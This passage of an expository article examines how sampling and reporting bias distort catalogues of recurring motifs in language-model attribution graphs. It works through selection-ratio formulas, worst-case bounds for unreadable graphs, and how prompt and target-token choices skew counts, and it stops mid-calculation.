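# Sampling and reporting bias in catalogues of attribution-graph motifs

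## Attribution graphs, motifs and what a claim of recurrence says

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrives at one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the units that were active during the computation, and its edges show how strongly each unit raised or lowered the activity of later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, compare these graphs across prompts and find that some patterns, which they call motifs, recur. A published list or count of motifs is a catalogue.

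A catalogue can mislead readers about which motifs are common inside the model. A motif is listed only if someone traced a prompt whose graph contains it, managed to read that graph, and thought it worth showing, and each of these steps can favour some motifs over others. Sampling bias occurs when the cases researchers collect differ systematically from the population, and reporting bias occurs when the cases they publish differ systematically from those they collected.

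### From a prompt to a graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model could have done the same or memorised a similar sentence, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

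Looking at the model's own units does not help much either. A language model of this kind combines attention layers, which move information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another, with multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process the information at each token. A single MLP neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, get around this by training a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs from units that are easier to interpret. These units are the features. If $x^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features there are

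$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a weighted sum over the active features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many features match a concept a person can name, such as Texas.

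Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement model produced the same next token as the original on half of a test set. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a term at every layer and token equal to the transcoder's error there, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. In the graph, these terms become error nodes, which feed into other nodes but receive no input and have no interpretation.

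Freezing those parts also makes the direct interactions between features linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that pass through no other feature. The total input to a feature equals the sum of its incoming edges, so the graph is an exact account of the patched copy. It leaves out why the attention heads moved information from one token and not from another. The OpenMOSS group has since added nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, can generate graphs of this extended kind for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

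Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale the inputs of each node so that they sum to one, and call the resulting matrix $A$ again. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is then $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. They remove the nodes with little influence on the output. The default setting cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The number of nodes kept depends on the chosen threshold. For one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 0.95 kept 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 kept 55, and 0.7 kept 27.

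Pruning a graph affects which features a reader can count. Lindsey and colleagues traced three prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in three languages. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

Finally, a person reads the graph and merges features that play the same role into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt these include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, so the supernodes in their diagrams reflect human judgement. The finished diagram has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, a path from "capital" through "say a capital", and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

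### Motifs of wiring and motifs of role

Some motifs are wiring patterns. The best-known is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Each of its three edges can be positive or negative, which gives eight types. A loop is coherent when the sign of the direct edge matches the product of the signs of the two indirect edges. In the Dallas graph, "Texas" features raise the output "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin" features, and all three edges are positive. Lindsey and colleagues call this structure a coherent feedforward loop, a term they take from the biologist Uri Alon.

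In biology, calling a pattern a motif usually involves testing whether it occurs in a network more often than chance would produce. Each organism has one gene-regulation network, so biologists can search it from end to end and count every pattern. Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, set out to explain why the eight types of feed-forward loop occur at markedly different frequencies in the networks of *E. coli* and baker's yeast. A pattern can be over-represented without being among the most frequent. In the neuronal circuits discussed in *Stochastic dynamics and synchronization in motif-based neuronal networks* (2026), single neurons and coupled pairs are the most frequent elements, while feedforward loops are rarer but more common than in random networks. *Graph Additive Models disentangling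 feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) uses a common form of the test, which compares counts with those in rewired copies of the network where every node keeps its number of connections.

Motif counts in attribution graphs need a baseline because the graphs are dense. Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. It also has no cycles, as the formal definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes explicit, so any three mutually connected nodes form a feedforward loop. In a graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, about 45% of the 44,850 possible pairs have an edge. If the edges fell at random, about 9% of the 4.5 million possible triples would be feedforward loops. That is nearly 400,000 loops, half of them coherent if the signs were random too. Real graphs are not random, so this is only an order-of-magnitude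 estimate, but at such a density practically every graph contains the motif, and the share of graphs that contain it is uninformative. A count becomes informative when it is compared with counts in rewired copies of the graph, or when someone has merged the features into supernodes, though it then depends on how they merged them.

The wiring in a graph also depends on the tool used to build it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the whole chain into features of layer 1. A count of long chains would therefore differ between the two tools, even for the same model and prompt. Some findings do hold when the units change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replicates one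 of the Haiku case studies with raw neurons in place of transcoder features and reports analogous results.

Other motifs are defined by the roles their features play, so nobody can find them from the shape of a graph alone. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and declines to answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that receive positive input directly from features active in any dialogue between a user and the assistant, so the model declines by default. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The motif consists of a default response and something that switches it off, and a person or program can recognise it only after labelling both.

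This motif is hard to count because attribution graphs show only active features unless the researcher asks for others, and on the Jordan prompt the suppressed features are inactive or weak. Lindsey and colleagues saw the override because they compared the two prompts and looked specifically at the "can't answer" features. A survey that traced each prompt once, starting from its output, would find default circuits mainly on prompts where the default was not overridden.

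A component can also play the same role in two prompts but be wired differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines sentences that mention two people, where the model has to supply the right name, in two templates that differ in the order of the names. The same attention head copies the name into the output in both templates, but its input signals are entirely different. This would count as one motif in a catalogue of roles and two in a catalogue of wiring.

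### The list in the Biology paper

The closest thing to a standard catalogue is a section of the Biology paper titled "Commonly Observed Circuit Components and Structure". Lindsey and colleagues present its ten entries as broad observations from studying many graphs, but they don't give the number of graphs or a count for any entry. Instead they use quantity words, which refer to different things.

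| Entry | Quantity words | What the words count |
|---|---|---|
| Paths run from input features through abstract ones to output features | "in most prompts" | Prompts |
| Convergent paths and shortcuts between two nodes | "often" | Pairs of nodes |
| The same feature active on many neighbouring tokens | "in many cases" | Features |
| Edges that skip layers, sometimes from the first layer to the output | "sometimes", in "extreme cases" | Edges |
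| Important information stored on new lines and punctuation | "in several instances" | Case studies |
| "Default" circuits | "several instances" | Circuits found |
| Earlier tokens have nodes only in early layers | "often (though not always)" | Pruned graphs |
| One feature, different relevant facets in different prompts | "often" | Features |
| Late features that suppress the token about to appear | "often" | Unclear |
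| "Boring" nodes with an obvious function | "a large fraction", "usually" | Features and edges within a graph |

A recurrence frequency is the share of graphs in a stated population that contain a motif. Only two entries have roughly that form, the one on input, abstract and output features and the one on early attention. The phrase "a large fraction of active features" describes a share within one graph, and the entry on facets concerns a feature's behaviour over several prompts, so no single graph could contain it. The entry on skipped layers includes the remark that cross-layer transcoders make such edges much more prominent. The entry on early attention is about pruned graphs, where pruning has removed the later-layer nodes on earlier tokens.

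Lindsey and colleagues hedge their list throughout. They put a question mark after the heading on suppressing features, and they describe their case studies as "existence proofs" and a biased sample. The list becomes misleading if a later reader treats "often" as a rate. The paper comes close to giving a rate when it reports features for planned rhyme words in "about half of the poems" investigated. It adds that the other half may reflect gaps in the transcoder, or that the model may not always plan. Half is therefore the rate at which the tool detected planning, and the model could have planned in anywhere from about half to all of the poems.

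### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Ameisen and colleagues write that pruning yields sparse, interpretable graphs "for arbitrary prompts". They mean that the method will run on any prompt, though the phrase makes it easy to mistake these collections for fair samples. Their claim that the method runs on any prompt has held up. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* released a library that lets anyone produce graphs for popular open-weights models, and the computation takes from a few seconds to a minute or two for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The results are not always readable, however, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

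Estimating how often a motif occurs requires a random sample of prompts. The sample must be drawn from an explicit source of prompts and target tokens, called a sampling frame, by a chance procedure that gives each item a known probability of selection. Prompts that someone picked for no particular reason meet neither condition. People who type whatever occurs to them are likely to type short, clean sentences with a one-word answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, but without a sampling frame nobody can state which population those graphs represent.

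In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts and target tokens at random from an open dataset, but to measure how often the replacement model agrees with the original rather than to count motifs. They kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, in order to leave out "boring" ones. Counting motifs in the graphs of such a sample would give a real frequency, though for a narrow population. The population would include "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes correctly with 65% confidence, but exclude hallucinations and any answer of which the model is nearly certain.

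### Four claims about a motif

The weakest claim a researcher can make about a motif is that it exists, meaning that the model uses the mechanism on at least one prompt. Supporting this claim takes one graph plus an experiment on the original model, because the graph describes only the replacement model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running the experiments. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features then weakened the "Texas" features and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". An existence claim doesn't depend on how the prompt was found, so a researcher may try a thousand prompts to find one that shows the motif, though a lenient test will pass by chance somewhere in a thousand tries.

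A motif recurs if it appears in more than one graph, so a claim of recurrence needs a rule for when two patterns are the same. The Oakland graph has California features where the Dallas graph has Texas features, so the two match if features are compared by role but not if they must be identical. Requiring identical features can be far too strict. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. It also matters how much the prompts differ. The Oakland prompt is a variation on a template, whereas the addition features from "36+59" were also active on an academic citation, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing the feature that adds 6 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is much better evidence of recurrence than the Oakland graph, although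 Lindsey and colleagues found the citation by looking at texts on which the feature was already active. A claim of recurrence also needs a baseline for how often features recur by chance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used such a baseline and found that the features that best predict a concept appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

A frequency claim puts a number on recurrence. Write $m_i = 1$ if the graph of prompt $i$ contains the motif and $m_i = 0$ otherwise; the claim is that

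$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

over a stated population of $N$ prompts. It needs the population, a random sample from it or a complete count, a fixed rule for $m_i$, and an estimate of how often whoever applies the rule gets it wrong. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, come closest for the Dallas pattern. They constructed 100 such questions for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weights model, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step (each state once) and 50 with a country. Another language model grouped the features, and in 97 graphs it produced a supernode for the intermediate place. The authors then inspected the three failures by hand: two graphs had suitable features that the software had missed, and one had none. If all 97 hits are sound, the motif was present in 99 of 100 graphs and the software detected 97 of those 99.

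The 99% figure comes from capital-city questions that Patel and colleagues wrote for the purpose, so it does not carry over to other text. Their software also ignores the flow of attribution between features, so it counted the presence of a role, Texas or its equivalent, and did not verify the route from city to state to capital in each graph. They did confirm by experiment that suppressing the intermediate supernodes lowers the probability of the correct answer.

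Universality is the strongest claim. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this speculative. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) reserves "motif" for a pattern that repeats within one network and "universality" for repetition across networks. A motif could therefore appear on every prompt in Haiku and still not be universal. To support a claim of universality, researchers need to estimate the motif's frequency, using the same definition, in each of many models that differ in architecture and training.

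The existing evidence falls well short of that. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a structural similarity of 52% to 82% for modular-arithmetic circuits across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, and cautions that claims of "universal" motifs would need substantially broader evidence. Even within a single model, the overlap between circuits for different tasks varies with the attribution method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two tasks shared between 11% and 31% of their combined circuit under one method, and more under another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found both the two-step route and the shortcut for the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, using nearly the same prompt. This extends the existence claim to a second model, but on a question that researchers already knew to work.

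## How selection changes an observed frequency

Suppose a share $p$ of the graphs in a population contain a motif, and a share $f$ of the graphs in a catalogue contain it. The two shares differ when graphs with the motif are more or less likely to reach the catalogue than graphs without it. A graph's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the catalogue. Let $s_1$ be the average inclusion probability of graphs with the motif and $s_0$ that of graphs without it.

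Of $N$ graphs in the population, $Np$ contain the motif, and about $Np\,s_1$ of these reach the catalogue. About $N(1-p)\,s_0$ graphs without the motif get there too. The observed frequency is therefore

$$f = \frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}.$$

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the share of graphs with the motif divided by the share without it. A frequency of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. In this form,

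$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s_1}{s_0},$$

so selection multiplies the true odds by the selection ratio $s_1/s_0$. How much of the population the catalogue covers does not matter. If $s_1 = s_0$, a catalogue with one graph in a thousand gives the right frequency on average, and if they differ, a catalogue with half of all graphs can be far off. The only cost in the harmless case is a smaller sample and so a wider confidence interval, as *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* notes in a medical setting.

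$s_1$ can equal $s_0$ even when selection is not completely random. For example, tracing only short prompts does not bias the observed frequency of a motif that is equally common in short and long ones. The same catalogue can therefore be accurate for one motif and badly wrong for another. Researchers who set the inclusion probabilities can correct the bias by weighting, but a collection of case studies comes without those probabilities, and $f$ alone cannot determine both $p$ and the ratio.

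Biologists who identify bacteria by sequencing DNA have the same problem, since some species release their DNA more easily than others. McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019), in *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*, model each step of the laboratory work as multiplying each species' abundance by a fixed factor for that species. In their illustration, an equal mixture of three species is measured as 4%, 72% and 24%, because the procedure detects the second species 18 times as efficiently as the first, and the third 6 times as efficiently as the first.

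### Tracing, reading and showing

The selection ratio splits into one factor for each of these three stages. For graphs with the motif, let $t_1$ be the probability of being traced, $r_1$ the probability that a traced graph is read, and $w_1$ the probability that a read graph is shown. With $t_0$, $r_0$ and $w_0$ for graphs without the motif,

$$\frac{s_1}{s_0} = \frac{t_1}{t_0}\times\frac{r_1}{r_0}\times\frac{w_1}{w_0}.$$

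This holds exactly, whether or not the stages are independent, because each probability is conditional on the graph having passed the earlier stages. For the same reason, a reading ratio measured on hand-picked prompts may not hold for random ones.

Suppose a motif has a true frequency of 20%, and tracing, reading and showing each favour it by 1.7 to 1. At the reading stage, for example, an annotator might manage to read 34% of the graphs that contain the motif and 20% of the others. The odds start at 0.25 and rise to 0.43 after tracing (a frequency of 30%), 0.72 after reading (42%) and 1.23 after showing, which is an observed frequency of about 55%. Together, the three stages multiply the odds by 4.9. The figure of 1.7 is an assumption, but a bias of that size would be hard to notice at any single stage.

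The distortion can also run downwards. If every stage disfavours the motif by the same factor, the 20% shrinks to about 5%.

| True frequency | Observed, each stage favours the motif 1.7 to 1 | Observed, each stage disfavours it 1.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 20% | 55% | 5% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 80% | 95% | 45% |

Two motifs that are equally common in the model, at 20% each, could thus appear in a catalogue at 55% and 5%.

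Actual selection can be far stronger than this. To try out open-ended exploration, Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 short Wikipedia snippets, leaving out cases where the next token was a stop word or too predictable. Their software annotated the graphs, a language model rated them for interest, and the researchers reviewed ten by hand and presented two. In one of the two, features for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North", which they interpret as a sign of planning. If ten of the 1,000 graphs had contained this kind of planning, a graph with it would have been 99 times as likely to be presented as one without. Patel and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and claim no frequency, but a reader who counted published examples would be using numbers of this kind.

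### Motifs that selection hides

A filter can reduce a motif's inclusion probability to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures what percentage of the features in its graphs correspond to single neurons, using up to 200 graphs per model from prompts sampled from a public text collection. The prompts had to be 8 to 20 tokens long and free of repetition, and the model had to predict the next token correctly but with a loss above 0.2, or a probability below about 82%. These filters are sensible for that purpose, but in a motif count they would exclude every mechanism that needs more than 20 tokens of context, and probably most of those that copy from earlier in the text. An excluded motif would have an observed frequency of zero whatever its true frequency, and no later correction could recover the true value.

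Other motifs are missing from graphs that reach the catalogue. Transcoder graphs do not explain attention, so a motif in which one feature determines where the model attends has no edge for its central step. The grouping instructions in Patel and colleagues' pipeline forbid groups for grammatical or structural patterns, such as features that promote a preposition or the word "is". A count based on those groups would find few motifs of sentence structure even if the model used them often.

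Unlike an excluded graph, which drops out of the count, a graph whose motif is missed stays in and counts as a graph without it. If annotators detect the motif in a share $d$ of the graphs that have it and never report it by mistake, the observed frequency becomes $d$ times the $f$ of the selection formula. Lindsey and colleagues found rhyme-planning features in about half of their poems, but $d$ is unknown in that case. The two errors can also cancel. With $d = 0.36$, the inflated 55% in the worked example would fall to about 20%, which happens to be the true frequency.

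### More graphs do not help

Suppose the biased catalogue in the worked example grows from 100 graphs to 10,000. The 95% confidence interval narrows from about ±10 percentage points to ±1, but it stays centred around 55%, and the true value of 20% lies far below both intervals. An estimate from a random sample of two prompts would have a smaller mean squared error than the estimate from the 10,000 graphs.

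This has happened with real surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. A Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, though its margin of error was too small to see on the chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a larger survey was also less accurate in India, where one with a median size of 25,000 had an average error of 37%, against 14% for one with a median size of 2,700.

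Bradley and colleagues split the error of a sample mean into three factors:

$$f - p = \rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $n$ is the sample size, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it was recorded. In a population of a million prompts, the motif with a true frequency of 20% would appear in 55% of a catalogue of 10,000 graphs if the correlation between having the motif and being in the catalogue were about 0.09. For a population of 100 million, a correlation of 0.009 would be enough. Correlations this small would be very hard to rule out by looking at how people chose their prompts.

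### What the unread graphs could contain

At the reading stage, researchers at least know which graphs are missing. Suppose a researcher draws prompts at random from a sampling frame, traces all of them, can read 25% of the graphs, about the same share as Lindsey and colleagues, and finds the motif in 80% of those. If $u$ is the share of unread graphs that contain the motif, the true frequency is

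$$p = 0.25\times 0.8 + 0.75\times u.$$

The data contain no information about $u$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so $p$ could be anything from 20% to 95%. That range is 75 points wide, equal to the unread share. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the general approach, which economists call partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that the limits are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the missing cases. Tracing ten times as many prompts would not narrow the bounds, because three quarters of the new graphs would be unreadable too.

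Many researchers would instead treat the unread graphs as similar to the read ones and report 80%. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and it sets $r_1/r_0$ to 1 in the selection formula. The worst-case bounds allow that ratio to range from 0.21, when every graph without the motif is readable, to 16, when every graph with it is. Researchers can look for a narrower range that they can defend. For example, if graphs with the motif are one to two times as likely to be read as graphs without it, the true frequency lies between 67% and 80%.

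Critics usually object that such bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954 but later played it down for that reason. Manski replies that a wide range honestly reflects what the data support, and that each assumption that narrows it makes the conclusion somewhat less credible. Even a wide range can settle some questions. For example, a lower bound of 20% refutes a claim that the motif occurs in fewer than 10% of graphs.

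A second team can tighten the bounds with weaker assumptions than "missing at random". Suppose it draws its own random sample from the same frame, reads 60% of its graphs by another method, and finds the motif in 30% of the graphs it reads. Its bounds are 18% to 58%. If both teams define the motif the same way, the true frequency has to lie in both ranges, so between 20% and 58%.

This all assumes that the prompts were drawn at random. When people pick the prompts by hand, the untraced prompts are missing data too, and because they make up almost the whole population, the bounds on the motif's frequency run from roughly 0% to 100%.

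### Comparisons that survive

Selection can change two frequencies without changing their order or odds ratio. Suppose a motif occurs in 50% of arithmetic prompts and 20% of factual prompts, an odds ratio of 4. If selection multiplies the odds by 4.9 in both groups, the catalogue shows 83% and 55%. The odds ratio is still 4, but the arithmetic frequency now appears to be 1.5 times the factual one instead of 2.5 times. If selection favours the motif by the same factor but only in factual prompts, the catalogue shows 50% for arithmetic and 55% for factual prompts, reversing the order.

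Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, set out the general rule. With $s_{1a}$ for the inclusion probability of an arithmetic graph that contains the motif, $s_{0a}$ for one that does not, and $s_{1b}$ and $s_{0b}$ for the factual graphs,

$$\mathrm{OR}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{OR}_{\text{true}}\times\frac{s_{1a}/s_{0a}}{s_{1b}/s_{0b}}.$$

Selection does not change the odds ratio if the selection ratio is the same in both groups. For example, tracing arithmetic prompts ten times as often as factual ones does not by itself change the odds ratio.

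Jiang and Ding also show the direction of the error in a common case. Suppose arithmetic graphs are more likely to be included than factual ones, and graphs with the motif are more likely to be included than graphs without it. If the two advantages add, the observed odds ratio is too low. For example, say a factual graph without the motif has a 10% chance of inclusion, and each advantage adds 20 points. The motif then triples the chance for a factual graph, from 10% to 30%, but raises it only from 30% to 50% for an arithmetic one, so a true odds ratio of 4 would be observed as 2.2. When the advantages add, an observed odds ratio above 1 is therefore a lower bound on the true one. When selection depends on some third property, such as prompt length, the remedy is to compare graphs that have the same value of that property. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011)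 calls variables that make this work "bias-breaking".

If the selection ratios are unknown, an author can still try several. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) compared COVID-19 deaths between users of two kinds of inhaler, using only patients who had reached hospital. The odds ratio was 1.07. Doubling the assumed odds of death among the missing patients in one group raised it to 1.28, and halving them lowered it to 0.81. This analysis was possible because death registries showed how many people had died outside hospital. The equivalent for a catalogue would be a record of the graphs that nobody managed to read.

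Comparing two motifs within one catalogue is riskier. The ratio of their observed frequencies is

$$\frac{f_A}{f_B} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}\times\frac{s_A}{s_B},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the average inclusion probabilities of graphs containing each motif, so a ranking by frequency is also partly a ranking by how easily graphs with each motif get in. The 6-to-21-fold figure for predictive features in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* is open to the same doubt. The strongest results, for toxicity and sentiment, come from a few features tied to particular words, and a set of prompts rich in those words would raise the figure.

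The error $s_A/s_B$ cancels when researchers compare the ratio $f_A/f_B$ between two catalogues made in the same way, say for two models. Errors in single frequencies do not cancel like this. In McLaren and colleagues' example, the third species falls from 33% of one sample to 20% of the next, but its measured share rises from 24% to 42% because the second sample is mostly a species that the procedure barely detects. When they checked their model of the bias against mixtures of known composition, the errors in the ratios were consistent across samples, while those in the proportions varied in size and direction.

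It is unclear whether the bias in a catalogue is equally stable, since a motif may be easy to read in one model or task and hard in another. Bradley and colleagues found that the error of the Facebook vaccine survey grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so its trend was wrong as well as its level. In March, its ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their criticism, objects that a rise in $\rho$ does not prove that the sampling had become more biased, and that the measure cannot show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. Both sides could use an official count of doses, but a catalogue of motifs has no such benchmark unless someone traces and reads a random sample.

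## Choosing which prompts to trace

Researchers cannot estimate the tracing ratio $t_1/t_0$ from the traced graphs alone, so they have to control it in advance. To do that, they need to know where their prompts come from and how likely each one was to be selected for tracing.

### Where the prompts come from

Many prompts in published work are hand-picked. Ameisen and colleagues list some they used while developing their method, including 'The opposite of "hot" is', '5 + 3 =', 'Mexico:peso :: Europe:' and the series 7, 14, 21, 28, 35. They designed these prompts to exercise basic abilities such as factual recall, analogy and arithmetic. Nearly all stop just before a short answer and contain little else. They also put 'calc:' in front of '36+59=' because their small research model does the sum much better with it. For their case studies, they concentrated on behaviour that did not depend mainly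 on where the model attends, since their graphs don't explain that. These are sensible ways to find clear examples, but each changes the chance of tracing some mechanisms by an unknown amount.

A template is a sentence with slots, which lets researchers change one thing at a time. If the slots take few values, researchers can run every combination. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, running all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" for numbers from 0 to 99. A count of how often a feature is active on those prompts has no sampling error, but it applies only to those prompts.

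The values used to fill a prompt template also affect which features a catalogue includes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a study by the company Goodfire of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. One feature suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones, but it is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. A catalogue built only from the 1711 prompt would list this feature as part of how the model compares numbers, while one built only from a 1745 prompt would omit it.

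Task datasets collect many questions of one type. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, has four tasks and covers five models. The six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* include addition, Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. These datasets are larger and more varied than a handful of favourite prompts, but they still contain only certain kinds of text. The circuit-finding methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compare each prompt with a slightly altered version that has a different correct answer. A question about a capital city can be altered this way, but a passage from the middle of a personal letter usually can't.

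The remaining source is ordinary text from a corpus, which is the easiest to sample at random. Ameisen and colleagues took short sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, excluding the books. The examples they print look nothing like the hand-picked prompts. Several read like patents, such as "arrangement, the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Another is film-like dialogue that ends in "Good", where the next word is "luck". Motifs that are common in a catalogue of case studies, such as planning a rhyme or looking up a fact in two steps, might be rare in text like this.

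### A prompt and a target token

An attribution graph explains one output token, so a researcher samples a prompt together with a target token. A passage of 500 tokens offers about 500 targets, each with its own graph. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for the next token, "Austin", shows a route through Texas. If the prompt stopped one word earlier, the graph for "is" would probably show how the model recognises the end of a noun phrase. The two prompts differ by one word, but only the first graph would contain a motif of two-step recall.

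People who write their own prompts choose which token to trace without noticing, because they end the prompt where the interesting answer begins. Corpus text requires a rule for choosing the token, and a rule that seems reasonable can bias the sample. If a researcher draws a document at random and then a token at random within it, a token in a 100-token document is ten times as likely to be selected as one in a 1,000-token document. Any motif that needs long context will then look rarer than it is, because long documents contribute too few tokens. To correct this, the researcher can draw tokens directly from the whole corpus, or keep the two-step draw and weight each graph in proportion to the length of its document.

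The target can also be something other than a token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces graphs back from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal state. The motivating example is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message in a neutral frame. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed", and a graph for that word would reveal little about how the model recognised the toxicity.

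The researchers tested whether probe graphs and next-token graphs capture different things by switching off features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe graph cut the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next token in a quarter of cases. A catalogue made only from next-token graphs will therefore undercount mechanisms that detect something without immediately affecting the output.

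### Correct answers below 80% confidence

Ameisen and colleagues filtered their random sample to keep only correct predictions made with a confidence below 80%. This made sense for their purpose, which was to compare cross-layer transcoders with per-layer transcoders and raw neurons, partly by how much of each graph's influence runs through features rather than error nodes. Ordinary text is full of near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a long word, which most tools would probably handle well. Keeping them would have raised every score and made the tools harder to tell apart. Graphs also took a lot of compute to make, so the evaluation used only 260, and it was reasonable to use them on harder cases.

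For a count of motifs, however, the filter removes a great deal. At the high-confidence end, it excludes most copying, because models tend to be very sure of repetitions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the model finds the earlier "Aunt" and repeats the name that followed it. The filter would also exclude most well-known quotations, fixed phrases and easy sums. The small model answers 98.6% of the two-digit additions correctly, so its confidence is probably above 80% on many of them.

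The requirement that the prediction be correct keeps only prompts where the model's first choice matches the next word in the source text. This excludes hallucinations and other mistakes, but also many reasonable predictions. One prompt in the sample is about paying students to work in a lab "over the", and the next word is "summer". If the model had preferred "weekend", the filter would have dropped the prompt. The excluded tokens therefore include many places where several continuations are acceptable, and such places are common in any text that a model writes freely.

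Suppose, hypothetically, that 25% of tokens pass the filter, 35% fail because the model is too confident, and 40% fail because its first choice is different. Let a motif occur in 10%, 60% and 20% of these groups. Its frequency over all tokens is

$$0.25\times 0.10 + 0.35\times 0.60 + 0.40\times 0.20 = 31.5\%,$$

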